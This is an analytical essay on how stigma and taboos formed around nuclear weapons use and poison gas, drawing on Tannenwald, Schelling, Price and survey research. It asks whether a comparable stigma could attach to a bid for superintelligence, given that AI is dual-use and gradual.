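# Why stigma attaches to rare acts more easily than to pervasive dual-use technology

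## What are norms, taboos and stigma, and what can they attach to?

Stigma is a mark of disgrace that lowers the standing of anyone who does, owns or defends something others condemn. Sociologists first studied it in everyday life, among people with prison records or visible disabilities. Scholars of international politics later borrowed the idea to explain why governments sometimes refrain from acts that no court or army could prevent. Their best-known case is nuclear weapons, which no state has detonated in war since August 1945.

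Some people who fear what artificial intelligence may become hope that a similar disgrace could attach to a bid for superintelligence, a deliberate attempt by a company or state to build AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. But exploding a nuclear weapon is a rare, visible act that everyone can recognise, whereas AI is part of ordinary work across the economy and improves gradually. Judging how much this difference matters requires distinguishing between norms, taboos and stigma, terms that people tend to use interchangeably.

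### Norm, taboo, stigma

A norm is a shared standard of what a given kind of actor should or should not do. For example, customers in a shop are expected to wait their turn. No statute requires this, and it doesn't apply to the shop assistant, but people glare at customers who push in. The political science paper *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) treats such reactions as the main evidence of a norm. Breaking a norm brings disapproval or stigma, while keeping it brings praise or, if the norm is deeply settled, no reaction. Calling something a norm does not imply approval of it. Slaveholders, and many people who held no slaves, once thought slavery appropriate, and the paper counts that belief as a norm too.

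A taboo is an especially strong norm against something that people consider dangerous or abhorrent, and they obey it largely without weighing the pros and cons. For example, most Europeans who pass a stray dog never think of eating it.

*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) explains why the first use of nuclear weapons is prohibited by a taboo and not just a norm. Part of the explanation is the rule itself. It is a prohibition, it concerns a danger, and people expect awful or unknowable consequences if anyone breaks it. It is also a bright line, a boundary so clear that observers agree whether someone has crossed it. The other part is belief, since use is taboo because leaders believe that it is. Politicians and generals began using the word "taboo" in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any record of non-use to point to. This reasoning is partly circular, but a taboo is a fact about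 what people think, so it is sensible to look for it in their thinking.

Stigma falls on a person who breaks such a rule, or seems to. Goffman, in *Stigma* (1963), traces the word to the Greeks, who cut or burnt signs into the bodies of slaves, criminals and traitors so that others would know to avoid them. In modern use it means an attribute that is "deeply discrediting", though Goffman adds that no attribute is discrediting by itself. In some American jobs, people without the expected college education hide the fact, while in others the few who have a higher education hide it for fear of looking like failures. Goffman also quotes a professional criminal who used to check that nobody he knew was watching before he entered a public library. Whether an attribute disgraces someone depends on what an audience expects of that sort of person. Similarly, the same arsenal can bring shame on one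 government and confirm the rank of another.

The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan divide stigma into components, which *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications* describes. People pick out a difference and label it, tie the label to undesirable traits, and separate "them" from "us", and those with the label lose status and suffer discrimination. This process requires power, because a group with no social, economic or political influence can disapprove of people but cannot make them lose status or suffer discrimination.

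### How an international norm forms

Finnemore and Sikkink describe the growth of a norm among states in three steps: persuasion, imitation and habit.

Scholars call advocates who persuade others to accept a new norm "norm entrepreneurs". After seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, the Swiss banker Henry Dunant helped to found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues then had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Advocates often begin by naming a problem. Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, reviews research showing that "disappearances" had no name as a category until Amnesty International treated them as one. Price also finds that a new norm does better when its promoters can graft it on to one that people already accept.

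Once enough states have adopted a norm, others start to copy them because they want legitimacy, a sense of belonging, and the good opinion of others. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach that stage, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930, by which time twenty states had adopted it. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, many without any domestic pressure to do so. The norm then becomes a habit. Doctors and soldiers learn it in training, officials stop discussing it, and it drops out of politics, just as few people now debate whether women should vote.

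Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the tipping point, after which states adopt a norm more by imitation than by persuasion, rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted it. They call this hypothesis tentative, and it rests on few cases. Suffrage fits it, as do landmines, where sixty states backed a ban by May 1997 and twice as many did by December. The nuclear ban treaty, which outlaws possession as well as use, fits badly. In 2017, 122 states voted for it, and by December 2026, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), 101 countries had joined or were in the process of joining, far more than a third. Yet all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from its first review conference, as did the allies that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. Delegates there agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but,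 Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports, put off setting up a trust fund to pay for this.

Finnemore and Sikkink hold that some states are "critical", meaning that a norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A ban on possession that no possessor accepts is a very clear example of a norm that lacks its critical states. Still, great powers cannot veto every norm. Margarita Petrova studied the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which the United States, Russia and China all opposed, and argues that new norms can take off because of such opposition. But Britain and France, which had produced landmines, came to support the landmine ban in mid-1997. No state that owns nuclear weapons has come to support a ban on them.

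### What stigma can attach to

People who call a technology "stigmatized" rarely mean all of it. Disgrace can settle on at least five different targets.

- **A word.** In 1963 Goffman could observe that people said "cripple" and "moron" in daily talk without a thought for what the terms had meant. Most speakers now avoid both, yet the people they described still meet discrimination.
- **A use.** Nobody minds whisky in the cupboard. Drinking it before driving is another matter.
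- **Possession.** An elephant tusk on the wall can embarrass an owner who has never been near an elephant.
- **A new installation.** A town may live with its old incinerator and still turn on the council that approves another one.
- **A line of research.** A biologist who announced a plan to clone a human being would lose colleagues long before any child was born.

A taboo on using a weapon need not extend to possessing it. Using nuclear weapons in war is taboo, but possessing them is not, at least for some states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States keep their weapons until they disarm, and denies them to its other members. Tannenwald notes that this is odd for a taboo, since the Hindu taboo on eating beef, for instance, does not include an exemption for stockpiling it.

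Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, go further and argue that the owners regard their arsenals as a source of status. As mayor of London, Boris Johnson warned that Britain without its Trident missiles would become "a kind of military capon". North Korea, by contrast, is stigmatized for owning the same kind of weapon because it broke the rules on who may have one. Sauer and Reveraert also describe a dispute over whether the stigma should attach to the weapons or to the states that hold them. Defenders of nuclear weapons would prefer that it attach to the weapons. Sauer and Reveraert reply that stigmatizing a weapon is pointless unless it changes the owner's conduct, and they are surely right, since a weapon has no reputation to lose.

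About thirty countries run nuclear power stations. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty affirms their right to do so, and a government loses no standing abroad by building one, however strongly its own voters oppose the site. Physicists at the weapons laboratories have careers and honours like other scientists. The word "nuclear" has met more resistance. Hospitals call scans based on nuclear magnetic resonance "MRI", and the usual explanation is that "nuclear" alarmed patients.

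When Tannenwald wrote, no treaty expressly outlawed the use of nuclear weapons everywhere. The ban treaty, in force since 2021, now does so for its members. It was also meant to move the stigma from use to possession, but so far it has done so mainly among states that had no nuclear weapons.

### Dual-use technology, discrete acts and gradual processes

A technology is dual-use when it serves both ordinary beneficial purposes and harmful ones. The gas centrifuge is a standard example. The same machines can raise the share of the fissile isotope in uranium to around 3 to 5 per cent for most power reactors or to around 90 per cent for a bomb.

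A discrete act either happened or did not, at an identifiable time and by an identifiable actor. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 is a clear example. A gradual process, such as burning coal, goes on continuously and changes by degrees, with no single moment at which it becomes a violation.

Dual use and gradualness often occur together, but neither implies the other. Dynamite is dual-use, since both quarrymen and terrorists use it, but each explosion is a discrete act. Smoking is gradual but has no major second use. AI is both dual-use and gradual.

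Many real cases mix an act with a process. India worked on nuclear weapons for decades, and for years its leaders called such weapons immoral. In May 1998 it carried out a series of nuclear tests, which Tannenwald writes shocked the world. The United States and Japan imposed sanctions within days. India's reactors, design work and stockpiles had been growing all along without comparable outcry, so the condemnation attached to the tests. The condemnation also faded. In August 1999 India declared that it would never use nuclear weapons first and rebuked the older nuclear powers for refusing to promise the same. By 2008 the main supplier countries had reopened civil nuclear trade with India, although it still had nuclear weapons.

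*Against all odds* (Hudson, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of stigma that organisations face. Event-stigma follows something that happened, such as a bankruptcy, and an organisation can recover from it. Core-stigma concerns what the organisation is and does every day, and the organisation cannot recover from it. Stigma can therefore in principle attach to a continuing activity, such as the use of AI, and can last longer there than stigma over a single event. It is harder to say how often this happens when much of the economy depends on the activity.

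### How to recognise stigma

Many things are rare or forbidden without being shameful. A driver with a parking fine has broken the law but can talk about it without embarrassment. Airlines gave up supersonic passenger flights for financial reasons, and people don't think less of those who flew on Concorde. A minister who raises fuel duty may lose the next election without being shunned afterwards. Stigma requires a loss beyond these legal, financial or political ones. Other people avoid the person and value their word, company or business less because of the association.

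Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, applies a demanding standard for stigma to the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt people think they are. The index labels states and even affects how much development aid they get, but Adler-Nissen does not count the label alone as full stigma, which would also require actual loss of status and discrimination.

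Excuses are another sign of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States kept explaining why it had to go on using landmines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do if it saw nothing wrong with them. Concealment and euphemism are similar evidence. The strongest evidence is when people refrain from an act that is legal, affordable and useful, and give disgrace as a reason.

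Restraint alone is weak evidence of a taboo. Tannenwald looks for the nuclear taboo in how people talk, in institutions and in behaviour. The political scientist Scott Sagan has objected that the behaviour fits prudence just as well, since leaders may refrain because they fear setting a precedent. Tannenwald replies that leaders themselves described a moral obligation and felt bound by it. Public statements of that sort are easy to make, so private ones are much better evidence, especially from officials who resented the constraint, and a serious test for stigma should look for them.

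Defiance alone doesn't show whether a stigma exists. Adler-Nissen distinguishes states that accept the stigma and try to live it down, as Germany did, from those that deny being deviant, as Austria did, and those that treat the stigma as a badge of honour, as Cuba did. A state that is proud to be an outcast may still suffer for it. But shame has little effect on states that have their own admiring audience, as the nuclear-armed states do in one another. So a test for stigma must always specify among whom the stigma holds.

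Why do shame and prohibition attach more easily to a rare act that everyone can recognise than to a dual-use technology that is everywhere and changes gradually? Has any taboo ever attached to a gradual process, and if so, did it attach to the process itself or to some word, use, possession, new installation or line of research within it? The answers determine whether anyone could make a bid for superintelligence shameful, and what exactly they would have to condemn.

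## How did nuclear use become a clear line when nuclear weapons come in every size?

In March 1945 American bombers firebombed Tokyo, killing between 80,000 and 100,000 people. By the estimates Tannenwald cites, the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima that August killed 70,000 to 80,000 people immediately, and the one dropped on Nagasaki killed about half as many. Most American leaders saw the atomic raids as a continuation of the air war. Pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists protested, but about 86 per cent of Americans polled soon afterwards approved.

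The number of dead, then, did not set nuclear weapons apart, and before long neither did the size of the explosion. Thomas Schelling points out in his economics Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), that by about 1960 engineers could build nuclear weapons with a smaller yield, or explosive energy, than the largest conventional bombs. One current American bomb, the B61-12, has settings from 0.3 to 50 kilotons of TNT, or from about a fiftieth of the Hiroshima explosion to more than three times its size. Yet using it in war even at the lowest setting would end the record of non-use that began after Nagasaki. People drew this line between nuclear and conventional weapons, and for most of the 1950s the American government tried to erase it.

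### The campaign to make nuclear weapons ordinary

President Truman began to treat the atomic bomb as different from rifles and cannon almost as soon as he had used it, though he later ordered an enormous nuclear arsenal. The day after Nagasaki he halted atomic bombing, telling his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he denied the armed forces custody of the bombs and gave it to a new civilian commission.

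In August 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. Tannenwald argues that stigma starts with this kind of classification. Grouping atomic weapons with chemical ones also mattered, because states had already condemned poison gas. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, worked to play down radiation sickness, apparently because he feared people would compare the bomb to gas.

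John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, thought it was a mistake to separate nuclear weapons from other weapons. In February 1953 he told the National Security Council that the United States should break down this "false distinction", and in October he told it, "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy paper under which the United States would consider nuclear weapons as available for use as any other munitions, partly because small nuclear weapons looked cheaper than the troops and tanks they might replace. All the armed services included small nuclear weapons in their plans, and the army shipped large numbers to Europe. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that people everywhere would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as they could get them.

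In 1954, Dulles and Radford discussed using atomic bombs to save the French garrison that Vietnamese forces had besieged at Dien Bien Phu, but they lacked a precedent. The historian McGeorge Bundy, whom Schelling follows, suggests that they wanted a successful strike both to win the battle and to make such bombs internationally acceptable.

A better opportunity came with the crisis over Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese mainland that the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held. The United States made a show of sending nuclear artillery to Taiwan. In March 1955 Eisenhower said that against strictly military targets he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Schelling takes this as exhortation more than policy, but he also thinks the case would have suited Dulles well. The weapons would have been short-range, the use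 defensive, and the targets invading troops at sea or on beaches with no civilians. Eisenhower might have authorised it, and the European allies might have approved. China did not invade. If it had, the accepted boundary might now run between big nuclear weapons and small ones, or between using them on cities and using them on fleets.

### Why the campaign failed

Opposition to nuclear weapons came from people who had none and had no say over them. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched a petition to ban the bomb, and 500 million people soon signed it. The Soviet Union clearly stood to gain from a ban, since it had the larger conventional army and the United States relied more on nuclear weapons. But after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, a movement that Moscow had not created spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan. Scientists had found strontium-90,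 a radioactive product of the tests, in animal bones and milk. Housewives, church groups and physicists marched, advertised in newspapers and sailed into test zones. Tannenwald argues that they changed how people saw the weapon, from a very large explosive to something more insidious, closer to a poison. From the mid-1950s most Americans told pollsters that their country should not use nuclear weapons first.

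Private remarks by men who resented this pressure show that it affected policy. Dulles told the National Security Council in May 1957 that world opinion would not yet accept nuclear weapons in local wars, and that the United States would look like "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier" if it used them. In August 1958 Eisenhower told advisers enthusiastic about new thermonuclear weapons that these were tremendously powerful, but less powerful than world opinion. Neither man shared the taboo, and Dulles still expected opinion to change. So in the 1950s the taboo restrained American leaders mainly through the stigma they expected from others.

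The line then hardened in stages. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear tests, and in 1963 they banned them everywhere except underground. States had never before banned the testing of a weapon. From 1961 the newly independent countries had enough votes in the UN General Assembly to pass resolutions calling for a ban on using nuclear weapons, and American officials felt obliged to show these countries some progress. President Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed for larger conventional forces in Europe so that NATO would not need to use nuclear weapons early in a war.

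In September 1964 President Johnson was campaigning against Barry Goldwater, who had spoken of small nuclear weapons as conventional. Johnson answered that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and that using one after nineteen years of non-use would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling finds the nineteen years most striking. In 1955 non-use had merely happened, but by 1964 Johnson spoke of it as an investment a president could squander.

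Other governments came to behave the same way, sometimes while denying it. Throughout the 1960s Soviet officials insisted that any war in Europe would be nuclear, yet the Soviet Union spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in such a war. It later lost a war in Afghanistan, and as far as Schelling could tell, there was no public discussion of using nuclear weapons there.

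### Two arguments against small exceptions

Johnson's phrase still needs a defence, because some nuclear weapons could be used without killing any civilians. A nuclear depth charge might sink a submarine far out at sea, and a nuclear landmine might close a mountain pass to tanks. Schelling reports two answers to people who ask what would be so terrible about such uses.

One explanation is that nuclear weapons are simply different, and that anyone who has to ask why wouldn't understand the answer. Schelling compares this to an axiom in logic, which people accept without needing proof. This fairly describes how a taboo feels to those who hold it, but it wouldn't persuade someone like John Foster Dulles, who didn't.

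The other answer relies on the danger of exceptions. Once an army has used one small nuclear weapon, it has no natural stopping place before the large ones, just as a recovering alcoholic has none after one little drink. Someone who accepts this argument can concede that the depth charge is harmless in itself and still forbid it because of what could follow. The prediction is untested, because nobody has fought a limited nuclear war, and Schelling qualifies it with "probably." People who accept the argument should worry most about the least destructive weapons, as the defenders of the line did, because a general or a president might talk himself into using those.

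### The neutron bomb and the peaceful explosion

The neutron bomb is a small nuclear weapon whose burst of neutrons can kill people at distances where its blast and heat are fairly moderate. Its promoters said it would kill soldiers without flattening the towns around them. American strategists argued over it in the early 1960s, and the debate returned in 1977, when the Carter administration considered building it and deploying it in Europe. The political theorist Stanley Hoffmann observed that in principle it met the requirements of just war theory, the traditional thinking on when and how it is right to fight. The warheads already in the American arsenal were far more destructive.

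Critics objected that the neutron bomb was too usable. Strategists spoke of a "firebreak" between conventional and nuclear war, after the strip of cleared land that stops a forest fire, and they feared that a mild nuclear weapon would make the firebreak easier to cross. After large protests, President Carter decided in 1978 not to go ahead with the bomb. President Reagan ordered production in 1981 and kept the weapons in the United States. Tannenwald thinks that only a strengthening taboo can explain the protests. That goes a little far, since West Germans had reason enough to dislike a weapon that NATO would have fired on their own soil. But it is hard to see why people who lived beside thousands of larger warheads would have marched against this one unless they cared about the line itself.

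Peaceful nuclear explosions were a harder test, because they had no victims. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission hoped to use nuclear explosives for heavy construction. Enthusiasts proposed harbours in developing countries, a bypass canal for the Nile and new river beds in northern Russia. While diplomats negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty between 1965 and 1968, the commission wanted it to allow such explosions, but the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted the term "nuclear weapons" to cover every nuclear explosion. The agency largely got its way, and the treaty forbids members without nuclear weapons to make "other nuclear explosive devices". The United States gave up its own programme in 1974, partly over cost, feasibility and pollution. Schelling thinks the decisive argument was that such projects would accustom the world to nuclear explosions and weaken the belief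 that they were inherently evil. In the same year India tested a nuclear device and called it peaceful, which gave that worry some support.

Defenders of the line applied it even to explosions whose peaceful purpose was obvious. In the 1970s some engineers proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismiss the idea without argument. They thought that even good thermonuclear explosions were bad and should continue to be seen as bad.

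The Soviet record counts against the fear that civil nuclear explosions would make nuclear war more likely. Soviet engineers set off more than a hundred of them between 1965 and 1988, for purposes such as digging reservoirs and putting out gas fires, without visibly bringing nuclear war closer. Perhaps the world paid too little attention to get used to them. The Americans also gave up little by abandoning nuclear excavation, since few people earned a living from it and ordinary explosives and bulldozers could do most of the work. A dual-use technology with millions of satisfied users would have had far more people to defend its harmless uses.

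### Did anyone have to invent the line?

A focal point is an outcome that people settle on without an agreement because each expects the others to find it obvious, and "no nuclear weapons at all" looks like one. The superpowers would have had to negotiate and measure a limit of, say, one kiloton, and neither would have had an obvious reason to choose one kiloton over two. On this account, the taboo is a convenient limit that both could settle on without discussing it.

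Tannenwald accepts that this helps to explain why a total prohibition won, but objects that focal points depend on culture, politics and the people involved. The line was not obvious in 1945. The air force classed the atomic bomb with other bombs, and Dulles proposed dividing weapons instead into those that destroy cities and those that destroy military targets, a distinction at least as close to the traditional laws of war. Tannenwald suspects that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

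The history favours her on this point, but the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Schelling himself calls the difference between nuclear and other weapons an established convention that might have been the result of luck. A weapon either sets off a nuclear explosion or does not, whatever its size, so there was a clear place to draw a line. Opponents of the bomb persuaded others to draw it there, and then defended it each time someone proposed an exception. Without the physical difference, they would have had to defend a limit of some number of kilotons, and every improvement in weapon design would have given the other side a reason to revise it.

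### Does the public share the taboo?

Fear of public revulsion may have restrained Eisenhower, but survey experiments have cast doubt on whether that revulsion is real. In these experiments, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a strike on al-Qaeda and varied how effective nuclear weapons would be. They found only a weak aversion to nuclear use. Support rose sharply when a nuclear weapon was more likely than a conventional one to destroy the target. Opponents mainly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against America or its allies.

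*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated Truman's choice of 1945 in a YouGov survey of Americans. Respondents imagined a ground war with Iran in which the president could march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock the government into surrender (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*). Of those told that the bombing would be conventional and kill 100,000 civilians, 67 per cent preferred it to the invasion. When a nuclear weapon would kill the same number, 55.6 per cent preferred the bombing. When it would kill two million, almost half still did, and 59 per cent said they would approve if the president went ahead (Washington Monthly, *Nuclear Testing*). Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that public support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures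 of war".

The gap between 67 and 55.6 per cent is the best measure of the nuclear taboo, because only the type of weapon differs. About 11 people in a hundred seem to have drawn the line that Johnson drew and changed their answer because of it. The effect is real but far too small for a taboo. The results also depended on the choices offered. In another version, respondents could instead accept a deal that left Iran's supreme leader a spiritual role without political power, and War on the Rocks reports that 41.1 per cent were willing to take it.

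Defenders of the taboo have several replies. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are invented and have no real political stakes. In a real crisis, people would hear from politicians they trust or detest. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with variations and concluded that legal and ethical norms against attacking civilians do constrain American opinion. One of the researchers involved wrote in an article carried by Iran Daily that support fell steeply after even slight changes to the form of the question, and fell most when respondents first thought about law or ethics. In Russia, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that respondents would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area, an aversion that concern for civilian deaths cannot explain.

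Other critics think the survey questions are too crude. Someone who approves of bombing Mashhad may be weighing moral demands against each other, such as protecting one's own soldiers and sparing foreign civilians, rather than abandoning morality for calculation. These critics also doubt that public polls reveal much about the officials who would make the decision, since those officials have spent their careers around arguments over nuclear weapons. This seems right, but if officials feel the taboo more strongly than the public does, the public is a weaker check on an official who does not feel it.

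Surveys designed to be more realistic suggest that public opinion on nuclear use can be swayed. In 2025 Sagan and Valentino showed Americans arguments for and against nuclear use side by side. Most arguments had little effect once respondents had read the counterargument, and moral and legal ones had much less effect than the warning that other states would follow the example, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account from CISAC, the Stanford centre where Sagan works. So the public seems more open to Schelling's argument about exceptions than to the intuition that nuclear weapons are simply different. But other considerations can outweigh a fear of precedent. In experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans reported in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as the expected number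 of American deaths rose.

### What stayed outside the line

The prohibition on use never extended to building or improving the weapons. Tannenwald concludes that decades of UN disarmament talks did far more to spread disapproval than to reduce warhead numbers. Gareth Evans (2026) writes in *The threat of nuclear weapons is greater than ever* that the nine nuclear-armed states own more than 12,200 warheads. All nine are modernising or enlarging their arsenals, and China has doubled its own to nearly 600 in a few years. Woolf (2026) notes in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that no binding agreement has limited American and Russian forces since the New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

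The stigma has sometimes affected weapon design. In 1993 the US Congress banned the development of new low-yield warheads, on the same reasoning that had defeated the neutron bomb. It repealed the ban in 2003, and by 2018 the Pentagon was planning low-yield warheads for submarine missiles. The Pentagon is now revising its guidance to give small nuclear weapons and limited strikes a larger role, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, says the purpose is to deter adversaries from using such weapons. But the analyst Joe Cirincione fears the plan will blur the line between conventional and nuclear forces, as Firstpost's *‘Blurring line between conventional, nuclear forces’* (2026) reports.

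Greater accuracy also makes the line harder to defend. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have estimated that an American strike on China's missile silos with existing long-range missiles would kill three to four million people, and that precise low-yield weapons might cut the toll to as few as 700. Dulles made a similar case in 1957, when he wrote that new designs could confine the destruction to the target. Many opponents of nuclear weapons condemn them for killing civilians indiscriminately, and an advocate of precise weapons can accept that objection and propose a bomb that avoids it. Opponents then have to argue that any nuclear explosion in war is unacceptable, however few people it kills, and the American surveys suggest that the public holds this part of the taboo least firmly.

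## Why is poison gas taboo when the chemical industry is everywhere?

Waterworks buy chlorine by the tonne to kill germs, and factories use far more of it to make plastic. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of chlorine cylinders and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Any government that did this today would disgrace itself, yet nobody thinks less of a government for having chlorine factories. Opponents of gas had to condemn its use as a weapon while accepting the rest of a large and useful industry, whereas opponents of the atomic bomb could condemn every nuclear explosion, including the peaceful ones, because hardly anyone depended on them.

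### How diplomats came to single out gas

In 1899, before anyone had a gas weapon, state delegates at The Hague agreed not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas. According to Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence*, they agreed largely because they thought the promise would matter little. When Germany violated the spirit of this agreement in 1915, it argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with howitzers. The other armies soon had gas too. Gas killed perhaps 90,000 of the nine million or so soldiers who died in the war, so the number of deaths doesn't explain why people came to see it as worse than artillery.

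In the 1920s the promoters of gas did much to make the public afraid of it. American and British chemical companies wanted tariffs and the chemical warfare departments wanted to survive, so their lobbies wildly exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas repeated these exaggerations. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts advised treating gas like high explosive and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, pushed through a ban on any first use instead. Delegates accepted it because it seemed to repeat old promises and would not stop anyone from preparing for chemical war. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its gas clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of gas in war.

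Price and Tannenwald explain the taboo mainly by accident and precedent. Each new ban cited the previous one, until a promise that few delegates had taken seriously looked like an ancient rule of civilised nations. They reject the idea that humans have a genetic aversion to poison. They are right that such an aversion could not explain why diplomats chose a total ban over the experts' limited one, but a revulsion against poison, inborn or learned, may well explain why audiences were so receptive to the lobbies' horror stories.

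No army used gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, although Germany murdered people in gas chambers on an enormous scale and Japan used gas in China. Historians usually give three reasons for the restraint on the battlefield: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and armies had not prepared to use it. Schelling thought reciprocity was the main reason. He writes that the Geneva Protocol merely gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose (*Arms and Influence*, reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, 2026). Both sides could also converge on "no gas" as a focal point, which they could not have done with "some gas".

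But the fear of retaliation also needs explaining, because both sides bombed cities despite knowing that the enemy would bomb theirs. Price and Tannenwald argue that they dreaded an exchange of gas more because decades of condemnation had already marked gas as a weapon that might not be used, and had kept armies from making it part of their ordinary equipment. They also point out that the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective and Japan could have threatened little in return.

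At first the stigma protected some people more than others. The Hague declaration bound its signatories only in wars with one another. During the American debate on the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed complained that it would stop the United States from using gas against "the next savage race" it fought. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36 and said that Ethiopia did not deserve to rank as a civilised nation. When Iraq used gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that they were "living on a civilized continent". But Iraq denied using gas until the last year of the war, and even then it claimed to support the general rule. Unlike Germany in 1915 or Reed in the 1920s, Iraq did not argue that gas was humane. In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price says that such denials helped the taboo because even those who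 used gas treated it as aberrant.

### A weapon defined by its purpose

The Geneva Protocol forbade using gas but not owning it, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate with it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and possessing chemical weapons, did not open for signature until 1993. It came into force in 1997, and 193 countries now belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees it. By 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared.

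The negotiators could not ban toxic chemicals, because industry, farming and medicine need them. A list of forbidden poisons would also have gone out of date whenever a chemist made a new one. So the Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, also covers poisons that have not yet been invented. Under the OPCW's published definitions, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in "types and quantities" consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

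Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the Convention also has rules about things they can check. It sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 includes sarin and mustard gas, and WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes its chemicals as having "little or no peaceful purpose". A country may keep no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but can also be made into mustard gas. A plant that handles more than a tonne of thiodiglycol in a year must declare it, and larger plants must admit inspectors. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics and killed many thousands of soldiers in the First World War. The threshold for declaring these is 30 tonnes a year. A plant that cannot avoid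 making a little of a warfare agent as a by-product may still operate, provided that the agent stays under 3 per cent of the output and the plant is open to inspection.

Chlorine is too common to be on any of these lists, but the general purpose criterion still covers it. A town waterworks can keep a dozen cylinders because its purpose is permitted and the quantity fits that purpose. If soldiers take one of those cylinders and drop it on a village, it is a chemical weapon. An army unit that has no water to treat but stores several hundred cylinders behind the front is a harder case. It has released nothing, and its commander may say the chlorine is for disinfection, but the quantity does not fit that purpose, so the unit is probably already in breach.

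The line around poison gas is less clear than the one around nuclear weapons. Anyone with the right instruments can detect a nuclear explosion, but someone has to work out what a chlorine cylinder was for.

### Chlorine in Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people. More than 100,000 people had already died in Syria's civil war, but Price (2013) observes in *The World's Red Line* that only the use of gas stirred the United States and others to act. President Obama threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the Convention and gave up a large stock of chemicals. Price (2013) argued soon afterwards that the attack had reinforced the taboo, since both sides denied responsibility and politicians everywhere condemned gas.

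The taboo then proved weaker for chlorine. Syria could keep its chlorine, as every country does, and from 2014 government helicopters dropped cylinders of it on opposition-held towns. Western governments protested but for years did little more. Obama said in 2015, correctly, that chlorine had not historically been listed as a chemical weapon, though using it in this way could be prohibited. His statement was much weaker than his threats over sarin. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017 after another sarin attack. A year later it bombed Syrian sites together with Britain and France after an attack on the town of Douma. Investigators later found that a chlorine cylinder had killed 43 people in that attack.

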